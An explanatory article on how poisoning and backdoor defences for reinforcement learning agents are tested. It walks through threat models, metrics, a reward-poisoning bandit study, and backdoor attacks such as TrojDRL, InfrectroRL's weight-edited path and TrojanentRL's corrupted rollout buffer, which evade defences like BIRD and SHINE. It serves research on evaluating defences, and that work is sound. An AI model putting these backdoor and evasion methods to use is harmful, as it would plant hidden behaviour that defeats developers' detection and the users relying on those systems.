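# How broadly defences against poisoning in reinforcement learning are tested

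## What does a test of a poisoning defence measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to steer vehicles, organise warehouse robots, trade stocks and fine-tune language models. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data the program learns from to influence what it learns. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, date the first poisoning attack against reinforcement learning to 2017.

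Designers usually test a defence by running a set of attacks, called the attack suite, against a program with the defence and a program without it. What the test measures depends on which attacks are in the suite and which numbers the designers report.

### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, the agent might be a program that steers a parcel-delivery robot around a small town. At any moment the town is in some state, which includes the robot's position, the traffic around it and the parcels still on board. The agent chooses an action, such as turning left at a junction, and the town moves to a new state. This change is called a transition, and it is probabilistic because a wheel may slip or a gate may be shut. The agent also receives a reward with the new state, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel and −5 for a collision. It cannot see the state directly, so it relies on observations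 from cameras and other sensors, and these observations may be wrong.

The rule that turns observations into actions is the robot's policy, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the total reward over a delivery round. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received ten steps from now counts for about 3.5. Most of the attacks and defences below concern deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy.

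The robot can learn online, from its journeys as it makes them, or offline, from a fixed log of journeys that somebody else recorded. The offline learner is the easier target. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker of an offline learner has all the data at once, whereas an attacker of an online learner must alter each reward as it arrives. Online poisoning also changes the data the robot collects later, because a robot with a distorted policy drives to different places.

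### Poisoning and test-time attacks

A poisoning attack changes the agent's policy, so the agent keeps misbehaving long after the attacker has left. A test-time attack leaves the policy unchanged and disturbs what the trained agent observes or does. For example, a sticker on a road sign can mislead a driving robot, but the robot drives normally again once the sticker is gone. A defence against one kind of attack may therefore do nothing against the other.

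The border between poisoning and test-time attacks is not sharp. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies agents whose network weights are fixed after training, but which improve by reading a running record of their own recent actions and rewards. False rewards in that record mislead the agent during deployment. Although this attack happens at test time, it is in substance poisoning, because the agent learns from the corrupted data.

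### Five ways in which attacks differ

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what it knows, and what and how much it can alter. Two experiments described as tests of "poisoning" may have threat models with almost nothing in common.

An attacker may corrupt the observations, actions, rewards or transitions, and Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) organise their survey of the field by these components. In the robot's case, the attacker could doctor camera images, override steering commands, falsify delivery scores or alter a simulator so that its streets connect wrongly. Many attacks affect more than one component.

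Attackers also differ in their goals. The crudest goal is to lower the return, so that the robot never learns to deliver. A more specific one is to force a policy of the attacker's choosing, such as a route past a particular shop. A third is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen signal, the trigger. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, describe the backdoor attacker as pursuing two competing aims, success and stealth. Success means that the agent takes the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger is in view. They define stealth as a small gap between the returns of the poisoned agent and a cleanly trained one when there is no trigger, so a stealthily backdoored robot would still deliver its parcels on time.

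The attacker may know everything (a white-box attack), nothing (a black-box attack) or something in between (a grey-box attack). Demontis and colleagues call the white-box case often unrealistic but useful, because it gives designers a worst case. BadRL, a backdoor attack from 2024, needs full access to the victim's training environment to work out where the chosen action does most harm. Rathbun and colleagues think such access is unlikely when the environment is proprietary.

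Then there is the budget, which usually has two parts: the share of steps that the attacker may corrupt and the size of each change. Published values lie far apart. Rathbun and colleagues report successful backdoors with less than 0.05% of observations poisoned, while Sasnauskas and colleagues let an attacker falsify the reward on up to 40% of steps. The size of a change can decide the outcome outright. Zhang and colleagues consider Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state. Suppose that the attacker may shift any reward by less than

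Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action) / 2,

where the gap is in true expected return and the minimum runs over all states. Then, under the usual conditions on the learning rate, the agent ends up with the optimal policy whatever the attacker does. With γ = 0.9 and a smallest gap of 2, that threshold is 0.1. A defence that "survives" rewards shifted by 0.05 in such an environment has survived nothing, as an agent with no defence would have survived too.

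Finally, attacks enter at different stages. Most papers assume an attacker who alters data during training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) adds two other points of entry: a software component that the developer downloads and trusts, and the finished model, whose weights an attacker edits before passing it on. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attack comes from another agent in the same environment, which can influence the victim only through its own actions. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), it comes from the simulator, which leaves the rewards unchanged. Editing a finished model is not strictly poisoning, because it corrupts no training data, but it produces the same kind of backdoor, and researchers run the same defences against it.

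### Families of defence

Filtering removes suspicious records before the agent learns from them. A robust learning rule keeps the records but limits the influence of extreme ones. For example, crUCB discards a fraction of the highest and lowest rewards seen for each action and averages the rest. Adversarial training exposes the agent to simulated attacks while it learns, in the hope that it will cope with real ones later. Backdoor defences try to detect or remove a planted behaviour. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists several methods: projecting observations into a "safe" subspace, reconstructing the trigger and retraining the agent to ignore it, fine-tuning the network, and planning ahead at test time. A certificate, such as the threshold Δ₁ above, is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the agent's action, or lower its return, beyond a stated bound.

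### The measures

Two of the common measures are returns: the return without attack and the return under attack. A third, regret, is the distance from the best possible behaviour, summed over the steps:

regret = Σ (reward of the best action − reward of the action taken).

Both returns and regret must be calculated from the true rewards, because the false rewards that the attacker feeds to the robot don't measure how many parcels arrived. For backdoors, tests can also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action.

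Names for the measures vary between papers. Vyas and colleagues use "clean data accuracy" for the performance of a backdoored agent relative to a clean one when no trigger is present, and "attack effectiveness rate" for the average drop in return when the trigger appears. Work on detection often uses a different kind of score. *PolicyGuard* (2026) rates defences by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen corrupted step than to a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it doesn't measure how much return a defence saves, because that also depends on what the robot does when the alarm goes off.

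None of these numbers is enough on its own. If a defence makes a delivery robot so cautious that it never leaves the depot, the robot delivers nothing, yet the attack success rate is zero unless the attacker wanted it to stay there. For backdoors, the return without attack is misleading on its own, because the attacker has worked to keep it high.

Two backdoor attacks can have very different success rates and still reduce the agent's return by about the same amount when the trigger is present. Vyas and colleagues ran four backdoor attacks on six Atari video games. In Space Invaders, one attack made the agent take the attacker's chosen action in 26.8% of cases and another did so in 100%, yet return fell by 72.6% and 73.4% respectively. If a defence had reduced the success rate from 100% to 27%, a table of success rates would have shown a large improvement, even though the agent might have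 been playing as badly as before. A test of a defence therefore needs to report at least performance without an attack and either performance or attack success under attack. For backdoors, there is a good case for reporting all three.

### An ordinary experiment

The study by Sasnauskas and colleagues is a convenient example because its simplest experiment has only one state. The agent chooses among five actions 500 times. Each action gives a randomly varying reward, with an unknown average between 0 and 1. This is like the robot choosing among five routes to the same house every morning and learning which is quickest.

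The researchers first fix the attacks and the budget. An attacker adds a different constant to the reward of each of the five routes, and a penalty discourages it from letting the overall size of the constants exceed 3. The false reward replaces the true one on 40% of steps. Shifting a route's reward by −2 on that share of steps lowers its average by 0.8, which will often make the best route look poor. Some attackers learn their constants by practising against a particular agent, another draws them at random, and one condition has no attack.

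The defence, AT-DPT, is a transformer network that trains alongside a population of attackers. The natural comparison is DPT, the same network trained without the attackers. The study also includes Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems of this kind, and the robust rule crUCB, among others. The researchers used tuned versions of the robust rivals, which matters because a badly tuned rival makes any new method look better than it is. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does the same for attacks, running each older attack at its best settings.

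They then repeat everything ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval. Repeating the training is easily confused with evaluating over many episodes. Vyas and colleagues evaluate over 150 episodes, and *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a backdoor defence, evaluates over 1,000 per environment. More episodes measure one trained agent more precisely, but only repeated training shows whether another agent trained the same way would turn out similar.

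The table shows the regret of four of the agents over 500 steps, so lower is better. In the last column, each agent faces the attackers that trained against its own method.

| Agent | No attack | Random attack | Attacker trained against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT (defended) | 13.0 ± 0.9 | 38.7 ± 1.7 | 24.2 ± 1.2 |
| DPT (undefended) | 11.5 ± 0.5 | 37.2 ± 1.2 | 59.4 ± 5.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 34.2 ± 1.6 | 94.3 ± 3.8 |
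| crUCB (robust rule) | 15.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 1.6 | 82.5 ± 5.1 |

The defence cuts the network's regret by more than half against trained attackers, but performs slightly worse than the undefended network when nobody attacks. Against random corruption it brings no benefit, and crUCB performs best. Someone who tested only random corruption would have judged the defence a failure and could have judged crUCB a success, because the ranking depends on the attacks as well as the agents.

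For the last column, Sasnauskas and colleagues tested AT-DPT against attackers from a run with a different seed, rather than the ones it had trained against. These are held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in designing, training or tuning the defence, but only just, because they came from the same procedure as the training attackers.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers often say that a defence withstood "adaptive" attacks, but "adaptive" has two unrelated meanings. The older one, at least in this literature, comes from work on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is complete, with knowledge of that defence and within the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes such attacks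 as the de facto standard for evaluating defences in that field. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a backdoor defence for reinforcement learning, uses the word in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, for an attacker that chooses each change to the reward using the agent's learning process as well as the current state, the action and the next state. Their non-adaptive attacker doesn't use the learning process. Under mild conditions, the adaptive attacker can force the policy it wants in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while the non-adaptive attacker needs exponentially many. Sasnauskas and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, for an attacker that draws on the agent's past interactions.

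A defence-aware attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence, and a history-dependent attack reacts to the agent's past behaviour. An attack can be either, both or neither. The trained attackers in the table above have no memory, so the study labels them "non-adaptive", but those in the AT-DPT row are defence-aware because they were trained directly against a defended agent. A reader used to image classification could easily take "non-adaptive" to mean that nobody had designed an attack against the defence.

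## Why do a few attacks overstate robustness?

An attacker can pick the most damaging attack the threat model allows, but a test covers only the attacks the designers thought of and had time to run. If the most damaging attack is not among them, the defence looks stronger than it is.

### An upper bound

Let A be the set of all attacks within the threat model, and let S be the suite, which is a part of A. Write J(a) for the average true return of the defended agent under attack a. Then

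min J(a) over S ≥ min J(a) over A,

because every attack in S is also in A, but the worst attack in A may be missing from S. The left side is the worst-case result of the test and the right side is the agent's actual robustness. A test therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and an extra attack can lower that bound or leave it alone, but never raise it. With regret, where higher is worse, the test gives a lower bound on the worst regret.

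Suppose the delivery robot has a return of 90 under falsified scores and 70 under doctored camera images. Its robustness is then at most 70. If a third attack brings the return down to 30, its designers learn that their figure of 70 was far too high, even though the robot itself has not changed.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make this argument for image classifiers and note that it extends to reinforcement learning. They call the gap between the true worst case and the measured one "obscurity". In ordinary testing, the average error on fresh data is an unbiased estimate, which may be too high or too low but gets closer to the truth with more data. The error under one chosen attack is biased downwards as an estimate of the worst case, and running more random seeds only narrows the confidence interval around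 the wrong number. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, finds the same asymmetry throughout computer security, where observations can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

Upper bounds are also a poor basis for ranking defences. If one defence has a bound of 70 and a true worst case of 20, and another has a bound of 60 and a true worst case of 55, the test ranks the weaker defence first.

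The inequality concerns the worst result, not the average, which a designer can raise by adding weak attacks to the suite. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) show that averages can mislead. They ran five agents against 432 versions of the same test-time attack on observations. The agent with the highest mean and median return failed catastrophically under some versions, while a lower-ranked agent never failed catastrophically. They recommend reporting the minimum return or the average over the worst few per cent of attacks, though they acknowledge that the minimum can be too conservative where an occasional failure is tolerable.

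Even the worst result depends on how the designers compute it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends finding the worst attack for each image and then averaging, instead of averaging each attack over all images and taking the lowest average. For a robot tested in two towns, the same method would give a tighter bound from the same runs. If one attack gives returns of 20 and 80 and another gives 80 and 20, each averages 50, but an attacker who picks the more damaging attack for each town holds the robot to an average of 20.

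A suite can also understate robustness. The inequality holds for true averages, but a test gives only estimates of them. With hundreds of attacks and few episodes for each, the lowest estimate will partly reflect bad luck. Andam and colleagues reduce this problem by running each attack for 1,000 episodes.

### Four sources of the gap

A suite of attacks can fall short of the worst case because it lacks a kind of attack, its attacks are poorly optimised, they are not adapted to the defence, or the designers tuned the defence on them. These problems often occur together but need different fixes.

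Even the strongest possible attack of one kind doesn't test a defence against other kinds. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the attacker's task as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which the victim is part of the environment. It covers attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, and shows that an attacker can compute or learn an optimal attack in polynomial time. In principle, then, designers could find the worst possible reward attack on the delivery robot and still not know how the robot would respond to a doctored camera image.

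Attacks are often far from optimal. Many are learning programs with settings such as a learning rate, and a badly set attacker does little harm. Andam and colleagues trained six defences and ran the same 432 attackers against each. They listed the strongest 5% of attackers for each defence (about 22 settings) and found little overlap between the lists. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another, so a designer who copies settings from an earlier paper may be running a weak attack without knowing it. Earlier work typically tried 30 to 200 learned attackers per agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), for example, trained 100 to 200 and reported the lowest return. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, which took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment for six defences.

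Testing a defence against many settings of a single attack may still overstate its robustness. On a simulated two-legged walker, Andam and colleagues ran 600 SA-RL attackers against the PA-ATLA defence. The lowest return was 4,701, compared with 5,781 under no attack, so the defence looked strong. Another attack, Robust SARSA, reduced the return to 1,624 under the same budget. In theory, SA-RL can find the best possible attack, so it fell short because the optimisation failed, even with hundreds of settings. Including other attacks also changed how the defences ranked. Under SA-RL alone, PA-ATLA beat Advis, the defence that Andam and colleagues propose, by 4,701 to 2,155. Over all the attacks, Advis had the better worst case, by 2,155 to 1,624, although returns varied a great deal between episodes.

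An attack may also be weak because it maximises the wrong quantity. Attackers of classifiers usually maximise a smooth stand-in for the error rate, because the error rate itself is hard to optimise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that this stand-in is an upper bound on the error, so raising it need not raise the error. Such attacks therefore tend to overestimate robustness. An attacker that maximises the delivery robot's wrong turns has the same problem, since it may use its whole budget on detours that lose no parcels.

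Uesato and colleagues measured how large the resulting error can be for image classifiers. When they replaced the original attacks with a stronger search, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to zero. The original attacks had failed to find many inputs that could still damage these classifiers' accuracy.

The clearest evidence that attacks which ignore the defence overstate robustness comes from data poisoning of classifiers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five filters that remove suspicious training records. None of the existing poisoning attacks they tried got past the filters, but those attacks had mostly been designed without filters in mind. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks that took the filters into account. With 3% of false records, these raised the error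 of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. One reason is that a filter that removes isolated records will pass a false record that has other false records close by. Results for linear classifiers don't transfer automatically to reinforcement learning, but a filter that removes odd-looking journeys from the robot's log also assumes that false records are outliers.

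The last source of the gap is testing a defence only on the attacks used to train it, which is like judging a model on its training data. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents retrained against a particular test-time attacker resisted only the behaviour they had trained against. They did badly even under random disturbances, which are weaker than the other attacks in that study. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, warns designers not to test only with the attacks they used in training, as reproduced in a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018).

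The problem can persist in a very large suite. Andam and colleagues chose the defences' settings by their performance against the full set of learned attackers, then reported performance against the same set. A lucky fit is less likely with 2,328 attackers than with 30, but none of the 2,328 was strictly held out.

### One defence, three suites

In the study by Sasnauskas and colleagues, the verdict on robustness changes with the suite of attacks. Their agent, AT-DPT, learns in use from the record of its own actions and rewards, while its weights stay fixed. The attackers falsify rewards in that record, so they poison this learning without touching the network's training data.

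The designers train the network in rounds. In each round it plays 200 simulated problems, each with its own attacker. The attackers then adjust to lower the agent's true reward, and the network adjusts to predict the best action from the corrupted record. The designers know the best action because they built the simulations.

The main test is again a five-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses among five routes. Each run has 500 steps, 40% of them corrupted, and a budget of 3, and the test is repeated ten times. The routes' average rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the best route averages about 0.83 and choosing at random averages 0.5. An agent that chose at random throughout would therefore have a regret of about 167.

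AT-DPT has two versions. One trained against fixed attackers, which always add the same constant to a given route's reward. The other trained against history-dependent attackers, transformers that read the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward. In the table below, the learned attackers trained against the corresponding version of AT-DPT, and all agents in a row face the same kind of attack. The figures differ slightly from those in the earlier table because these attackers trained for 400 rounds instead of 20.

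| Suite | AT-DPT, trained on fixed attackers | crUCB (robust rule) | DPT (undefended) | AT-DPT, trained on history-dependent attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 39.7 ± 3.8 | 32.0 ± 1.7 | 37.3 ± 3.5 | 41.4 ± 7.3 |
| Learned fixed attackers | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 88.4 ± 4.4 | 61.6 ± 8.0 | 38.0 ± 6.4 |
| Learned history-dependent attackers | 88.1 ± 20.0 | 85.1 ± 23.5 | 97.9 ± 18.6 | 37.1 ± 6.6 |
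| No attack | 13.8 ± 1.2 | 15.8 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 0.8 | 21.3 ± 9.0 |

The version trained on fixed attackers does worse than crUCB under random corruption, as in the earlier table, but looks strong against learned fixed attackers, with about a quarter of crUCB's regret. Against history-dependent attackers, its regret almost quadruples to 88.1, and any advantage over crUCB and the undefended network is within the noise.

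The intervals in that third suite are too wide to show that crUCB is better than AT-DPT, or that the adversarial training was useless. But the rise from 22.8 to 88.1 is far too large to be noise. Both kinds of attacker falsify rewards on the same share of steps and under the same nominal budget, but only the history-dependent ones have a memory.

An attacker's memory can matter more than the number of steps it corrupts. In a separate run, history-dependent attackers that corrupted only 10% of steps gave this version of AT-DPT a regret of 44.6 ± 17.7, about twice the regret that fixed attackers caused by corrupting 40%. A test that only raised the fixed attackers' poisoning rate from 10% to 40% would have missed this weakness.

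*What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) presents crUCB, which estimates each action's reward with a trimmed average. At a corruption rate of 40%, the version in this experiment discards the lowest 40% and the highest 40% of each route's rewards and averages the middle fifth. If an attacker lowers 40% of the best route's rewards by 2, the false rewards all fall in the discarded bottom 40%. The top cut then removes the highest true rewards, so the remaining fifth of all rewards is the lowest third of the true ones. With the noise in this experiment (a standard deviation of 0.3), the estimate is about 0.33 too low. A plain average would be 0.8 too low, so trimming helps a lot, but not enough, because neighbouring routes differ by only about 0.17 on average. Trimming works well against random corruption, which doesn't single out the best route.

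Training against history-dependent attackers largely closes the gap. Regret against such attackers falls to 37.1, and the highest regret for this version under any attack in the comparison is 42.6, from fixed attackers trained against Thompson sampling. The highest regret is 88.1 for the version trained on fixed attackers and 88.4 for crUCB. Training against history-dependent attackers does raise regret against fixed attackers from 22.8 to 38.0, and probably also raises it somewhat when nobody attacks (21.3 compared with 13.8, with overlapping intervals). Sasnauskas and colleagues call the difference against fixed attackers "quite small", which seems to understate an increase of two thirds. The increase is still small compared with what the other version loses to history-dependent attackers.

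Even 42.6 is only a lower bound on the worst regret, and there are signs that some of the study's attackers were weak. Thompson sampling had a regret of 94.3 against the fixed attackers trained to defeat it, but 106.3 against those trained to defeat AT-DPT. If both groups spent the same amount, perfectly trained attackers would do at least as much damage to Thompson sampling as attackers trained against AT-DPT. The two groups may have spent different amounts, however, because the budget is a penalty and not a hard limit.

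Comparing budgets provides another check, because every attack that is possible with a budget of 3 is also possible with a budget of 5, so the worst regret cannot fall when the budget rises. Yet learned attackers with a budget of 3 gave Thompson sampling a regret between 91 and 107, while those with a budget of 5 gave it only 54 to 65. The most likely explanation is that 20 rounds of training were too few for the larger budget, and Sasnauskas and colleagues ran longer training elsewhere to see it converge. Anyone who took the budget-5 figures at face value would wrongly conclude that Thompson sampling is more robust against stronger attackers.

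The same comparison shows why a test suite should keep crude attacks such as random corruption. A version of AT-DPT trained at a budget of 1 had a regret of 35 to 41 against learned attackers with a budget of 5, but 69.8 ± 12.6 against random corruption with the same budget. Training only on random corruption does not solve the problem either. At the original budget of 3, a network trained only on random corruption had a regret of 40.3 against attackers trained on the undefended network, compared with 24.1 for AT-DPT.

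Sasnauskas and colleagues acknowledge that they consider "a single attack specification per experiment", and suggest training on a mixture of fixed and history-dependent attackers in future. The limitation matters most in their larger environments, a grid world and a three-dimensional navigation task, where all the attackers are fixed or random. The paper therefore doesn't test the defence in these harder environments against the kind of attack that did the most damage to one version of it in the simplest environment.

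### When a narrow test is enough

No defence resists everything, and a narrow test is sound if the claim is equally narrow. In the inequality, narrowing the claim shrinks A until it is close to S, which also shrinks the gap. The claim for crUCB is suitably narrow. Niss and Tewari allow an attacker that knows all past and future rewards and can make false rewards as large as it likes. But at every moment, at most a fixed and sufficiently small share of the rewards from any one action may be false. They prove a bound on regret within those limits. The experiment above lies outside them because it corrupts each step with a probability of 40% and sets no cap for each action. It also uses a modified version of the rule. A regret of 88.4 therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it is a reason not to call crUCB "robust" without stating the limits.

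A narrower claim of robustness still has to be tested against strong attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients* says a defence should withstand both existing and future attacks within its stated threat model, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing with the strongest attacks that the threat model allows. A claim about fixed reward attacks is therefore unsupported if the fixed attackers used to test it had too few rounds of training.

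The limit must also match a real constraint on attackers. Suppose that the delivery company calculates its scores in a sealed system, and an intruder can alter the formula once, before the round begins, but cannot watch the robot or return. The intruder may then be able only to add a constant to each route's score, and 22.8 is the relevant figure. In the experiment, however, the fixed attackers already see each action and each true reward, so they could become history-dependent just by recording what they see. Assuming that attackers keep no such record is convenient for a test, but it would be strange for a company to rely on that assumption.

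The reply is strongest when there is no attacker. Niss and Tewari had in mind ratings from students and paid online participants, some of whom answer carelessly, and they cite estimates that 2% to 30% of such participants give poor answers. Because nobody in this setting is looking for the most harmful error, the worst case matters less, and crUCB's lead under random corruption is a real advantage. Uniform noise is still only a rough substitute for careless answers, which are generally not a random sample.

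Sasnauskas and colleagues conclude from their trade-offs that designers should select the class of attacks they expect in the intended application. This advice is sensible when the application limits what an attacker can do. Otherwise, the designer has to guess the attack correctly, and the attacker can choose one after the defence is in use. They also describe AT-DPT in their introduction as "robust against a wide range of reward poisoning attacks", which is a broader claim than their results support for the version trained on fixed attackers.

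## How do backdoor defences fare against attacks they were not tested on?

In the bandit experiment, a defence that did well against one kind of attacker did badly against another. Researchers have made the same comparison for backdoor defences, with results ranging from complete failure to almost no loss. The result depends largely on which trace of the attack the defence is designed to detect.

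### The usual attacks

TrojDRL, from 2019, was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning and is still the usual test. The attacker adds a small patch of pixels to some of the images the agent learns from. On those steps, the attacker also sets the reward to a fixed positive number if the agent took the action the attacker wants, and a fixed negative number if it did not. The agent learns that this action is rewarded whenever the patch is in view.

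BadRL uses fixed false rewards too, but poisons far fewer steps. SleeperNets calculates each false reward from the return the agent expects. Its backdoor provably works if the attacker can make the rewards as large as necessary.

BackdooRL targets two-player games. Its trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, after which the victim plays to lose. MARNet targets teams of cooperating agents and uses a texture as the trigger.

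### How the defences work

BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) both try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent until the trigger has no effect. Neither needs a description of the attack, but BIRD needs the agent's value network, which predicts future return, and SHINE needs a complete episode before it can identify the affected steps.

PolicyCleanse is a defence for two-player games. It searches for a backdoor by looking for abnormal total rewards, then trains the agent to unlearn the behaviour.

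The subspace method of Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defends an agent without changing it. It applies singular value decomposition to a set of clean observations to find the main directions in which they vary. During deployment, it keeps only the part of each observation that lies along those directions, which should remove a patch that never occurs in normal play.

Plan2Cleanse uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible continuations of an episode, to detect triggered behaviour while the agent is running.

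BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard monitor the agent's actions and make no attempt to find the trigger. BehaviorGuard gives each step a drift score,

drift = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²,

where pₖ is the probability that the agent now gives to action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Suppose the delivery robot usually turns left at a junction with a probability of 0.5, give or take 0.1, and otherwise turns right. If the probability of turning left jumps to 0.9, the drift score is 16, compared with an average of about 1 in clean runs. After five high scores in a row, BehaviorGuard starts to overrule the agent. At each step it has a 50% chance of substituting the action that was most common at that time step in clean runs.

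PolicyGuard fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, to 20,000 episodes of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment. It flags steps with high uncertainty, which indicates that their states and actions are unlike those in the episodes. PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps, so another system has to handle them.

### A count of the tests

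The table below is this reference's own count, covering the tests in four papers. The papers by Vyas and colleagues and by Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) come from attackers, and *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard* come from defenders. An attack counts as distinct if it has its own method. Changes to an attack's goal or implementation count as variants, and changes to a trigger's size or length do not count.

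| Defence | Distinct attacks | Variants | Trigger types | Environments | Any defence-aware attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 7: TrojDRL, InfrectroRL, BackdooRL, MARNet, a bounded-reward attack, two sequential attacks | 0 | Patch, opponent's moves, texture, sequence | 4 Atari games, 3 two-player games, 2 team-learning methods | No |
| SHINE | 7: the same as BIRD | 2 | Same as BIRD | 3 Atari games, 4 two-player games, 2 team-learning methods | No |
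| PolicyCleanse | 1: BackdooRL | 1 | Opponent's moves | 4 two-player games | No |
| Subspace method | 2: TrojDRL, Q-Incept | 1 | Patch | 4 Atari games | Yes, one |
| BehaviorGuard | 6: TrojDRL, BackdooRL, MARNet, a bounded-reward attack, two sequential attacks | 2 | Patch, opponent's moves, texture, sequence | 4 Atari games, 3 two-player games, 2 team-learning methods | No |
| PolicyGuard | 3: TrojDRL, BackdooRL, Q-Incept | 3 | Patch, opponent's moves | 3 Atari games, 4 two-player games | Yes, one |
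| Plan2Cleanse | 0 | 0 | None | None | No |

The count leaves out the experiments in the original papers on BIRD, SHINE, PolicyCleanse, the subspace method and Plan2Cleanse. A "no" in those rows therefore doesn't mean nobody has tried a defence-aware attack. Plan2Cleanse has no entries because none of the four papers ran it. PolicyGuard considered it but concluded that it didn't fit the paper's setting.

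TrojDRL appears in five of the seven rows. BadRL, SleeperNets and TrojanentRL, a recent attack that hides in a software component, appear in none, although each features as an attack in at least one of the four papers. The environments also overlap heavily. Every defence tested on Atari games was tested on Breakout and Space Invaders, and only the subspace method was tested on Q\*bert.

The number of attacks a defence has been tested against can also give a false impression of how much its designers tested it. BIRD and SHINE have the longest lists because other researchers tested them too, either to compare them with their own defences or as targets for new attacks.

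### Attacks on the finished model

The InfrectroRL attack needs no access to training. The attacker alters some of the weights in a finished model and re-uploads it for others to download. The altered weights form a path through the network that stays inactive on ordinary images and forces the attacker's chosen action when a particular patch appears.

Vyas and colleagues ran SHINE and BIRD against this attack on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, the games on which the two defences were originally used. As a control, they ran both defences against TrojDRL. The table shows the average return of the defended agents.

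| Defence | Game | Return under TrojDRL | Return under InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| SHINE | Breakout | 330.0 | 5.0 |
| SHINE | Space Invaders | 545.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| BIRD | Breakout | 275.0 | 16.9 |
| BIRD | Space Invaders | 548.0 | 263.5 |

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. With either defence, the agent won almost every point under TrojDRL but lost almost every point under InfrectroRL. Attackers who test somebody else's defence have little incentive to set it up well, but both defences worked against TrojDRL, the attack they were built for, so poor setup is an unlikely explanation for their failure against InfrectroRL.

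The defences may have helped a little in Space Invaders. Vyas and colleagues give about 600 as a typical clean score. Without a defence, InfrectroRL reduced the return by 73.4%, which would leave about 160. On that rough calculation, SHINE recovered about 7% of the lost return and BIRD about 24%. BIRD's results ranged from 115 to 620 across episodes.

Vyas and colleagues blame the failure on the defences' focus on finding triggers in the observations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because InfrectroRL's trigger is also a patch of pixels in the observation. A likelier reason is that InfrectroRL's attacker never gives the agent a false reward. An agent poisoned by TrojDRL has learned to expect a high return when it sees the patch, and its value network reflects that expectation. InfrectroRL alters only the policy network, so a search that relies on the value network or on unusual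 rewards has much less evidence to use. Retraining on ordinary images may not help either, because the altered path is inactive on those images and training would barely change it. None of the four papers tests these explanations, but a simple first test would be to run the defences against a version of InfrectroRL that also alters the value network.

#### The untested claim about TrojanentRL

The second attack that Vyas and colleagues introduce, TrojanentRL, corrupts the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's recent experience during training. The buffer then changes rewards and observations when it detects the trigger. Every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor, even if the developer changes the network's design or retrains from random weights.

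Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as completely robust against all defences that retrain or fine-tune the agent, including BIRD and SHINE. They ran no experiment to show this, but argue that a developer who suspects a backdoor will retrain with the same software, so the retrained agent will pick up the backdoor again.

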